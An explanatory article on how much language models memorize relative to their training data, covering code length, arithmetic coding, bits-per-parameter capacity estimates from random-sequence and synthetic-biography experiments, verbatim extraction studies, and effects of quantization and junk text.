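# How much language models can memorize, compared with the size of their training data

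## What is being compared, and in what units?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT build their replies from those probabilities one small piece at a time. Whatever the network retains from its training sits in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and these fit in an ordinary computer file. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Its training text ran to 15 trillion tokens, a token being the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. At two bytes per token that text would fill 30 terabytes, nearly a thousand times the size of the model. (Morris and colleagues themselves give 7 terabytes, but that leaves less than half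 a byte for each token and looks too low.)

So the file cannot contain all of its training text in its original form. Yet some models can reproduce long passages of theirs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how the larger Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter novel when given a short snippet from its opening. Models of this kind can also handle text written after their training. Explaining how one file can do both requires measuring the file and the text in the same unit, the bit.

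Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. During training, a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text. No step copies text into the model file, so any passage that ends up stored there does so because storing it improved the predictions.

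### Bits, entropy and code length

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which twenty such answers can single out one object among about a million, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 100,277 takes about 17 bits if every token is equally likely. In real text, some tokens are more likely than others, as "cat" is more likely than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". An outcome of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 carries one bit, a token with probability 1/8 carries three, and an almost certain token carries almost none.

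Entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome from a source, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) gives the example of a source that emits only two letters, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. An A takes 0.32 bits and a B takes 2.32, for an average of 0.72 bits per letter. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code that allows the original to be recovered exactly can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. A code based on the wrong probabilities uses more, and this higher average is called cross-entropy. For example, treating A and B as equally likely takes 1 bit per letter. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so every measurement of the bits needed to encode real text is a cross-entropy under some model.

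For a particular text, the cost under a model is its code length, the sum of the costs of its tokens:

$$L(x_1 \dots x_n) = -\log_2 P(x_1 \dots x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns this quantity into the size of a real file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a share equal to that symbol's probability. With the two-letter source, A gets 0 to 0.8 and B gets 0.8 to 1. To encode AAB, the encoder keeps A's share, then A's share of that (0 to 0.64), then B's share of that (0.512 to 0.64). The width of the final interval is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which is the probability of the message. Any number inside the interval identifies the message, and a narrower interval takes more binary digits to specify. Here the four digits 1001, which stand for 0.5625, are enough. A decoder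 given the same probabilities and the message's length repeats the divisions to recover AAB.

The code length of AAB is 2.97 bits, and the file came to 4. Rounding adds at most two bits per message, not per symbol, so a three-letter message gains nothing from the method, but in a long text the extra bits are negligible. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) ran the procedure in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, using language models to supply the probabilities. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced one gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3 per cent of its original size, and Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, reduced it to 8.3 per cent. They also point out that training a language model minimizes the cross-entropy, so it favours probabilities that give short codes.

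The 83 megabytes left after compression encode the part of the text that Chinchilla failed to predict. Nobody can recover the original gigabyte without them, so the 8.3 per cent figure does not show that Chinchilla contains Wikipedia. Because the decoder also needs the model, Delétang and colleagues computed a second figure that counts the parameters at two bytes each, which raised the compressed size from 8.3 to 14,008 per cent of the original. They estimate that a large model saves more space than it takes up only on data measured in terabytes.

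*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that extraction studies commonly test 50-token passages, each following a 50-token prompt. Suppose a model that never saw such a passage gives its tokens an average probability of 1/8 (a geometric average, since the probabilities multiply). Encoding the passage with this model takes 50 × 3 = 150 bits. Suppose a second model, which saw the passage many times in training, gives each token a probability of 0.99. Encoding the passage with this model takes about 0.7 bits. The second model therefore has about 149 bits of information about the passage that the first lacks. If each model draws tokens at random according to its probabilities, the second will produce the passage about three times in five, and the first about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts.

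### File size, capacity and recoverable text

How much a model stores can mean the size of its file, the amount of information in the file used to recall training data, or the amount of text that someone can extract from the model. These amounts differ widely.

File size is the easiest to state. In half precision, a standard format for running models, each parameter takes 16 bits, and the 32-gigabyte Llama model shrinks to 16 gigabytes with little effect on its performance. A parameter in this format can hold at most 16 bits, but this limit doesn't measure how much it holds about the training text. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to compress the parameters of a small network in this format, and reduced them only to 92.2 per cent of their original size. Noise is as hard to compress as densely packed information, so much of a parameter's 16 bits may still be unrelated to the training text.

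A model's capacity is the most information, in bits, that researchers have found models of its kind to store about their training data. Dividing capacity by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues put this at about 3.6 for small models trained on random data, less than a quarter of the 16 bits each parameter takes up in the model file. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating the number as a general fact about language models.

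The amount of text a model reproduces depends on the prompts and the number of attempts as well as its parameters. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Code length explains how the two figures can differ so much. They took a probability above 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage as evidence of memorization, a level that no comparable passage from a later book by the same author reached. A passage at that probability takes about 70 bits to encode, less than half of the 150 bits in the example above, so the model plausibly holds a good deal of information about it. Yet it would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the passage even once.

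### What "memorized" can mean

The word *memorized* is also loose, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several technical definitions now in use. Three senses matter for comparing models with their data.

In the sense closest to information theory, a model has memorized a text if the text has a shorter code with the model than without it. Morris and colleagues use this definition and divide the saving in code length into two parts. One is generalization, information about the source of the data, which would help encode any text of the kind. The other is unintended memorization, information about the particular text. To estimate unintended memorization, they use a reference model to stand in for knowledge of the source. They take the text's code length under the reference model and subtract its code length when the encoder may use whichever of the two models gives the text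 the higher probability. If the model that gave 1/8 per token is the reference, unintended memorization in the 50-token example is about 149 bits. The result depends heavily on the reference. For ordinary text, they use a larger model whose training data include all of the smaller model's. If the larger model has also memorized a passage, the subtraction counts that passage as general knowledge.

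A stricter sense of memorization requires extraction, meaning that a prompt gets the model to output the training text verbatim or with a small permitted number of differences. Every extracted text has a short code, but some texts with short codes can't be extracted in practice, such as the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

People also say that a model has memorized a fact when it can answer a question about it in new words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated documents about invented events. The researchers continued the training of several Llama and Gemma models on these documents, then asked questions that a strong model could not answer without having seen them. Recall of facts and recall of wording did not always go together. When invented documents made up half or all of the training material, the models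 appeared to learn the wording and nothing that carried over to related texts, so the researchers kept the share at 5 per cent. Varied documents that told the same events in several styles also improved the answers more than bare structured lists of the facts did. Counting recited passages can therefore miss much of what a model has retained, and the number of correct answers is a poor way to tell whether it can recite anything.

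A correct output does not prove, in any of these senses, that the model stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Storing the answer as 31 arbitrary digits would take about 103 bits. A model that can reliably double numbers doesn't need to store any of those bits, because it can compute the answer, and it could do the same for powers that no training text contains. However, this number is common enough that a model might well have stored it anyway.

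The same difficulty arises with ordinary prose. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes counting a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. Cooper and colleagues tried this test on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and the line passed. They then tried a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended, and found a short enough prompt for that too. They propose a matched comparison, running the test on training texts and on similar texts the model never saw, to measure how often texts pass just because they are predictable. They conclude only that passing the original test is no evidence either way about whether the model memorized Gretzky's line.

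### Lossless and lossy storage

Lossless storage, such as a ZIP file, returns the original exactly. Lossy storage, such as a JPEG photograph, makes the file smaller but returns only an approximation. Shannon's theorem shows that a code shorter on average than the entropy must lose information. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) describes a photocopier that altered a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13 because the machine had stored one label and reused it. The copy still looked perfectly sharp. Chiang claims that a chatbot's fluent errors also come from lossy compression.

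The blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (Computational Complexity, 2023) objects that training is a different kind of compression. Training removes the randomness from text, as a factory removes the water from orange juice, and generation adds fresh randomness. That seems to describe ordinary generated prose better, but neither comparison fits the Harry Potter case, where the same words come back. Lemley and Cooper instead describe the blur as uneven. Most training text leaves only a general trace, while some passages survive exactly or almost exactly, so a single model can be lossy for most of its training data and lossless for a little of it.

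Some conclusions about what lossy compression keeps are based on sizes alone, without looking inside the file. For language models, the reasoning is that the parameters can hold only a small fraction of the information in the training text, so the model cannot have stored that text, and that since it still predicts text well, including text it never saw, it must have found structure in the data. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, boasted in 2022 of having compressed two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes, or one or two bytes per image. Chiang imagines someone who must save all the text on the Web in one per cent of the space it needs, and so writes a program that finds statistical regularities and keeps those.

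## How many bits of random data can each parameter store?

Random data has no patterns that a model could use to compress it. If each token is drawn uniformly and independently, neither the earlier tokens nor any number of other sequences from the same source help to predict the next one. A model can therefore encode a sequence in fewer bits than its entropy only if it has stored something about that particular sequence. With ordinary text, the saving would also reflect what the model has learned about English.

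A model can appear to have stored a random sequence by chance, but the apparent savings are almost always small. Its probabilities over all possible sequences add up to 1, so it can't give many of them much more than an equal share. For a random sequence that played no part in training, the chance of saving *k* bits or more is at most 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, scored 1,024 unseen random sequences as a check on their training runs, and the apparent savings stayed below a quarter of a bit per sequence.

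### The classical limit of two bits

Researchers first answered the question for the perceptron, a network with a single layer. In its simplest form, it multiplies each of *N* input numbers by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Suppose someone draws *P* random inputs and tosses a coin to decide the right answer for each. Some setting of the *N* parameters will give all the right answers if *P* is small, but no setting will if *P* is large.

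Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 where the change comes. A perceptron divides the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary, and Cover counted the ways in which such a boundary can divide *P* points that have no accidental alignments:

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

Coin tosses can assign 2ᴾ different sets of answers to *P* inputs. A perceptron with *N* parameters can learn any of these sets as long as *P* is no larger than *N*, and exactly half of them when *P* = 2*N*. With 2 parameters and 4 inputs, for instance, it can learn 8 of the 16. A large perceptron can almost always learn slightly fewer than 2*N* random answers, but almost never slightly more. Each answer is one bit, so a perceptron can store about 2 bits per parameter.

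Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. She calculated what fraction of the possible parameter settings gives every right answer, as *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* recounts. The limit depends on how many parameters are in use. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) calculates that a perceptron restricted to half of its inputs can fit half as many random patterns, whichever half it uses. The limit doesn't come from the file format used to store the parameters, because these calculations treat parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits.

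For networks with more complicated structure, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested networks that process a sequence one step at a time, a common design for language models before the present one. They trained each network to attach random yes-or-no labels to random strings of bits. If a network gets a fraction *p* of *b* labels right, the information it holds about them is

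$$I = b\,[\,1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,]$$

A network that gets all of 1,000 labels right stores 1,000 bits. One that gets 900 right stores only 531, because correcting its answers requires knowing which 100 are wrong. One that gets 500 right stores nothing. An automatic search adjusted the number of labels and the training settings to maximize the number of bits stored, running more than a thousand trials at each network size. The maximum was between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average, and the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters over several orders of magnitude.

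### Defining what a language model has stored

A language model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and its usual training data are far from random. Morris and colleagues therefore wanted one definition that would cover both random data and text. Write *X* for the training data, Θ̂ for the trained model, and *H*(*X* | Θ̂) for the bits still needed to write down the data when the model is available. Everything the model holds about the data is then

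$$\mathrm{mem}(X,\hat\Theta) = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta)$$

This total includes generalization as well as unintended memorization. To leave only unintended memorization, they give the encoder a reference Θ, which stands for knowledge of the source, in both terms:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(X,\hat\Theta,\Theta) = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta,\hat\Theta)$$

Both formulas use entropy, which belongs to a random source, but a researcher usually has one trained model and one particular text. Morris and colleagues restate the definition with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No method can compute that length in general, so in practice they substitute code lengths. Unintended memorization of a text *x* then becomes

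$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)\big)$$

where *L* is the code length under the reference model or the trained model. A text that the reference encodes at least as well as the trained model counts as zero.

The result depends on the choice of reference for ordinary text, but not for uniformly random tokens. The most anyone can know about the source of random tokens is that every token is equally likely, so the reference code length is known exactly and is the same for every sequence. Random tokens also have no patterns to generalize, so unintended memorization equals total memorization.

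The memorized information must be in the model file. Suppose a random dataset contains 10 million bits, and encoding it with a trained model takes only 4 million. Anyone with the model and those 4 million bits can reconstruct the whole dataset. No code can shorten random data on average, so the other 6 million bits must come from the model.

Capacity is the largest total over all possible sources of data, for a given training procedure *T*:

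$$\mathrm{Capacity}(T) = \max_X \; \mathrm{mem}(X, T(X))$$

Under this definition, the same network could have a different capacity if it were trained another way. Because nobody can try every source of data, Morris and colleagues trained on random datasets of increasing size and took the largest total amount of memorization they found.

### Filling small models

Their vocabulary had 2,048 (2¹¹) tokens, so each random token carried 11 bits. Each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits, so a dataset of *N* sequences held 704*N* bits. They trained models with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on these datasets for a million steps each. The models had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They then subtracted the total code length of the training sequences under the trained model from 704*N*.

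On small datasets a model stored nearly everything, and the total rose in step with the size of the dataset. Beyond a certain size the total stopped rising. One of their models had 6.86 million parameters and levelled off at 2.51 × 10⁷ bits, which the paper's table gives as 3.65 bits per parameter. In bytes this is about 3.1 megabytes, as much information as some 35,700 of the sequences contain. (A figure caption in the paper gives this model's capacity in megabytes where only megabits fit.)

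A dataset of 10,000 sequences would fit well within this model's capacity. If it trained on 100,000 sequences and the plateau held, it would memorize an average of 251 of each sequence's 704 bits, leaving 453 to encode. The total would be the same whether the model memorized about a third of every sequence or all of about a third of them. If it spread the bits evenly, nobody could recover any sequence by sampling, because each would still have a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁵³.

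Tan and colleagues found the same plateau when they trained LoRA adapters, small sets of parameters added to a finished model whose own parameters stay fixed. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits of a dataset of 2,048 sequences. The total stayed at 620,000 bits with 4,096 sequences and rose only to 653,000 with 8,192, although the largest dataset held 5.8 million bits.

Storage per parameter varied with the number of layers in the model and their width. When Morris and colleagues trained models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, they measured between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter, with an average of 3.51. In fp32, a 32-bit format, the range was 3.02 to 4.23 and the average was 3.83. Their headline figure of 3.6 lies between the two averages, and their lowest measurement is about 21 per cent below the headline figure.

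They also checked that the bit is the right unit. If capacity is a fixed number of bits, the way those bits are cut into tokens and sequences shouldn't matter, and the total for a model with *n* parameters should follow a simple rule:

$$\text{bits stored} \approx \min(\text{bits in the dataset},\; \alpha n)$$

where α is the number of bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used this rule to predict how much a model would store when they changed the length of the sequences, and the predictions were off by 1.7 per cent on average. They report an average error of 1.8 per cent for changes in the size of the vocabulary, though the rows of their table come closer to 1.5. Either way, the model filled up at about the same number of bits.

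The paper was later published at ICML 2026 under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?* Its abstract still gives the estimate of about 3.6 bits, and Tan and colleagues cite the conference version for the fp32 average of 3.83.

### Most of the precision goes unused

Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 doubles the size of the model file, but it increased average storage by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The models used about 22 per cent of the available bits at 16-bit precision and 12 per cent at 32-bit. The extra bits hold very little additional data, though they may help training run smoothly, since each step changes a parameter only slightly.

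Rounding a model's parameters after training is another way to test this. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how much training text models could still reproduce word for word after rounding. At 8 bits per parameter, the models lost almost nothing. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its memorized text and a little under half of its general ability, measured by how well it predicted ordinary text. The average length of correct recitation fell from about 28 tokens out of 32 to about 12.

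This loss need not contradict the capacity estimate, even though four bits is more than 3.6. The estimate is an average, and nothing in training arranges the information in the first four digits of each parameter, so rounding can damage information that would have fitted if arranged more economically. The result at 8 bits is easier to interpret. It shows that the finest digits contribute almost nothing to reciting text, which suggests that gzip could hardly shrink the parameters of a small network because many of their digits were noise.

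### Do other experiments find the same number?

The closest replication is by Tan and colleagues, who used the same sequence length and vocabulary size. Their model had 2.2 million parameters and had already been trained on Wikipedia articles. Because its predictions were fitted to text, it initially needed 1,165 bits to encode each random sequence, instead of 704. Training had to remove this excess before any storage could be measured. When they trained all of the model's parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found and well within their range for models of different shapes.

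They also recorded how storage grew with training, for the whole model and for adapters attached to different parts of it. A transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and most later language models, alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The table gives bits per trained parameter.

| What Tan and colleagues trained | Parameters trained | After 16,000 steps | After 64,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
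|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Large adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

Stopping at 16,000 steps would have given a figure of 3 bits per parameter for the whole model instead of nearly 4. At the end of training, the amount it stored was still growing by between 2 and 4 per cent with each doubling of the training time. Adapters on MLP layers stored one and a half times as much as adapters on attention layers, with almost the same number of parameters. So parameter count gives only a rough idea of capacity.

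One of their experiments shows how a single number elsewhere in a network can hold storage back. They attached the large adapter to a model with random, untrained parameters, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The cause was the scale of the model's output. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and in this model the highest possible score was about 3.8 while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The favoured token could then get a probability of at most

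$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2047} \approx 0.02$$

Encoding a token at that probability takes about 5.6 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of the 11 bits per token, however well it learned the sequence. Adding one trainable parameter that multiplies the scores raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter, which is more than the same adapter stored when attached to the model trained on Wikipedia. Earlier training on text evidently did not increase the amount of random data the adapter could store.

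Song and Ye (2026) measured a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to very small transformers, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Their models saw four random tokens and had to produce a fifth, and only the fifth counted. They also trained with weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, and dropout, which switches off part of the network at random. Both are common measures against memorization. The set-up differs from that of Morris and colleagues in too many ways to show which difference matters most, and Song and Ye describe their figures as amounts achieved, not as an upper limit for this type of network. But one would expect such a low result if capacity depends on how a model is trained. The figure of 5 bits for older networks also fits this explanation,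 since it came from a long search for the settings that stored the most.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) objects that the estimate of 3.6 bits applies to well-trained models at a specific dataset size and doesn't show how capacity changes as datasets grow. The objection is only partly fair, because Morris and colleagues varied the dataset size to find the plateau. The 2026 paper instead examines how wide a transformer must be to memorize *N* items perfectly, and finds that the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of *N* over the range tested.

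This logarithmic growth is slower than it would be if each parameter stored a fixed number of bits. In that case, the width would have to grow roughly with the square root of *N*, because the number of parameters in a layer rises roughly with the square of its width. Logarithmic growth can't continue forever if the items are independent, because the data would eventually exceed the size of the model file. Over the range tested, something other than storage space may have set the minimum width.

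### Limits of the measurement

All of these experiments train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps and isn't guaranteed to find the settings that store the most. The results are therefore lower bounds on what the networks could hold. An argument that a model has no room for something requires an upper bound, and the only strict one is the size of the file, at 16 bits per parameter in half precision. Treating 3.6 bits as a ceiling assumes that ordinary training doesn't find a much better arrangement than these experiments did. That assumption is plausible, since ordinary training isn't designed to store as much as possible. The runs of Morris and colleagues on their largest datasets also hadn't converged after a million steps, so the height of the plateau is least certain there.

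The models are also tiny. The largest had about 20 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has 3,500 times as many. Tan and colleagues used an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters but trained only an adapter with 1.15 million. The adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when they stopped after roughly 160 exposures to each sequence (an exposure is one time the model sees a given passage or fact during training).

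Filling a large model with random data would take trillions of tokens of training. Tan and colleagues' large adapter reached 2.91 bits per parameter after about 2,000 exposures to each sequence, and 3.40 after about 32,000. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 41 million random sequences, or 2.6 billion tokens. Showing it each sequence 2,000 times would mean processing over 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

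A model trained on an ordinary task may also use very little of its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers, in three passes. They compared how much training shortened the code for the training answers and for the answers to 2,000 other additions, then corrected for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. The adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, although at 2 bits per parameter it could have stored more than 4 million. The underlying model could already solve most of the problems, so storing individual answers would have helped little.

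The same researchers also tested random answers, which a model can learn only by storing them. They hid questions about invented users in the training material, each with a random eight-digit number as its answer, which carries 26.4 bits. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 of those bits after three exposures, 18.9 after twelve, and 23.8 after forty-eight. It had ample room for all of these numbers from the start, so the number of exposures limited how much it stored.

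## How many bits of fact can each parameter store, and why do estimates differ?

A model can only learn a random sequence by storing every token. In a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", only the name and the date are new information, because a model that has learned ordinary English can predict "was born on". A model may also read the same fact in hundreds of different sentences. To measure its capacity for facts, researchers therefore have to count the bits in the facts and ignore the wording around them.

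### Counting the facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). Real facts are hard to count in bits because nobody knows how much one fact helps predict another. The researchers therefore used a program to invent people. It gave each person one of 160 million possible names and picked the other details independently and at random.

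| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this depended on the employer and so added no information.

Names add a few more bits. Specifying a name using only the list of possible names takes log₂(1.6 × 10⁸), or 27.3 bits. A model that has learned which *N* names are in use can give each a probability of 1/*N*, which reduces this to log₂ *N* bits. The difference, log₂(1.6 × 10⁸ / *N*), is the number of bits each name adds. With 10 million people this is 4 bits, so each person accounts for 51.6 bits and the whole dataset for about 5.2 × 10⁸. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 260 million parameters to store the dataset.

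Trained models rarely know everything perfectly, so Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the stored bits from the model's loss, which is another name for code length. They add up the loss on the names and values and leave out every other word. Measured in bits, the formula is

$$\text{bits stored} = N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{values}})$$

where *N*₀ is the number of possible names, *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and the two ℓ terms are the average code lengths of a person's name and details under the trained model. This is the same kind of subtraction that Morris and colleagues use for unintended memorization. The reference code length is known exactly here too, because the researchers chose the probabilities themselves. Partial knowledge also counts. A model that has narrowed a person's employer down to two equally likely companies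 has stored 7 of the 8 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a model file must contain at least this many bits to predict random biographies so well. The proof concerns random datasets because a designer could build any one fixed dataset into the structure of the network, which would then need no parameters to store it. The result is a lower bound on what the model has learned, since it leaves out things like the grammar of the sentences and the spelling of the 300 universities.

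### Two bits per parameter

The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models used the GPT-2 design with two small changes. Each biography had six sentences in random order, and a program picked each sentence from 50 templates. A model could therefore train on 1,000 biographies of the same person without an exact repeat.

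After training on each person's information 1,000 times, the best models at every dataset size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost all of it. The shape of the network made little difference as long as it had at least two layers. Other invented data gave the same result, with 1 to 50 attributes per person and 10 to 10,000 possible values for each part of an answer.

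The models could also answer questions using the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half. It could give about as many facts in answers as it could complete in a biography. The gap was noticeable only in models that were filled to capacity, where accuracy on the questions was lower by a factor of 1.2.

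Varied wording made this possible. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored slightly less than before, because they used some of their capacity to memorize the arrangement of the sentences. The same researchers had earlier found that models trained on fixed biographies could recite the facts but answer almost no questions about them. So two models can store nearly the same number of bits even though only one can answer questions. In another test, where Llama 2 rewrote each biography in 40 ways, the models again stored about 2 bits per parameter, so storing more versions of a fact takes little extra capacity.

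Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. The storage figure extrapolates a measured trend to a model 14 times larger than the largest they tested. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks has much weaker support, because they don't measure how much knowledge those texts contain. They estimate that the texts total up to 20.5 billion words and say they believe these hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would be less than 0.7 bits per word. To store that much, the model would also need about 1,000 exposures to every fact.

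The figure of 2 bits also depends on which parameters the researchers counted. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. The biographies used only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so the researchers left out the rows for the rest. This reduced the smallest standard GPT-2 model from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Counting the unused rows would have lowered the estimate from 2 bits per parameter to 1.4.

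### Exposures, precision and experts

The best models stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, half as much as after 1,000 times. The number of exposures matters for real training data, where a well-known fact may appear many thousands of times and an obscure one only a handful.

Shorter training also showed that designs learned at different speeds, though they could eventually store nearly the same amount. At 1,000 exposures, even models with no MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues, however, found that adapters on attention layers stored much less than adapters on MLP layers. The results may differ because adapters are added to a finished network, while the models without MLP layers were trained that way from the start. At 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5, and the Llama and Mistral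 designs stored less than GPT-2 by a factor of 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap between designs to gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of signals together and are harder to train.

Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training caused no measurable loss of facts, even in models that had stored as many facts as they could. An 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, so these models used at least a quarter of the available space. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Lack of space can't fully explain this drop, because 4 bits is still twice what each parameter had been holding. Allen-Zhu and Li used one particular rounding method and suggest that good 4-bit models may need training that accounts for the rounding. *Bits and Memories* found a similar pattern for word-for-word recall.

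Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8 per cent of their parameters for any one token. These models stored less per parameter than models without experts, by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. The factor would have been about 11 if only the active parameters could hold the facts. So the capacity of these models depends mainly on their total number of parameters.

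### The effect of junk text

The largest loss of capacity came from mixing in other text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which one eighth of the tokens came from biographies of people the models would later be tested on. The rest were "junk" biographies of people drawn from a separate group of 100 million. After 100 exposures to each of the tested people, the models stored up to 20 times less about them than they did without the junk.

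The junk mostly slowed down the learning of useful facts rather than filling the models up. The models had little chance to learn the junk, since with 200,000 useful people, each junk person would appear only about 1.4 times in training. (The paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the seven-to-one ratio.) The models also recovered with more training. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the loss in useful facts stored fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000.

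When the junk seven eighths of the training data consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as fast as they did without junk. It also helped to mark the useful text. The researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". This reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the models matched those trained without junk for 100 exposures. The training data didn't explain the token, so the models must have learned during training that the text after it was worth storing.

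These were all biographies of one kind, and ordinary web text is much more varied. But much of the Web consists of details that appear once or twice, such as product serial numbers. A model trained on it may therefore store far fewer than 2 bits per parameter of the facts people ask about, even if it has the capacity for more.

### From biographies to real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how models memorize real facts in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they trained models directly on triples of subject, relation and object, and the number of facts a model could memorize grew roughly in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, the database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1 trillion parameters.

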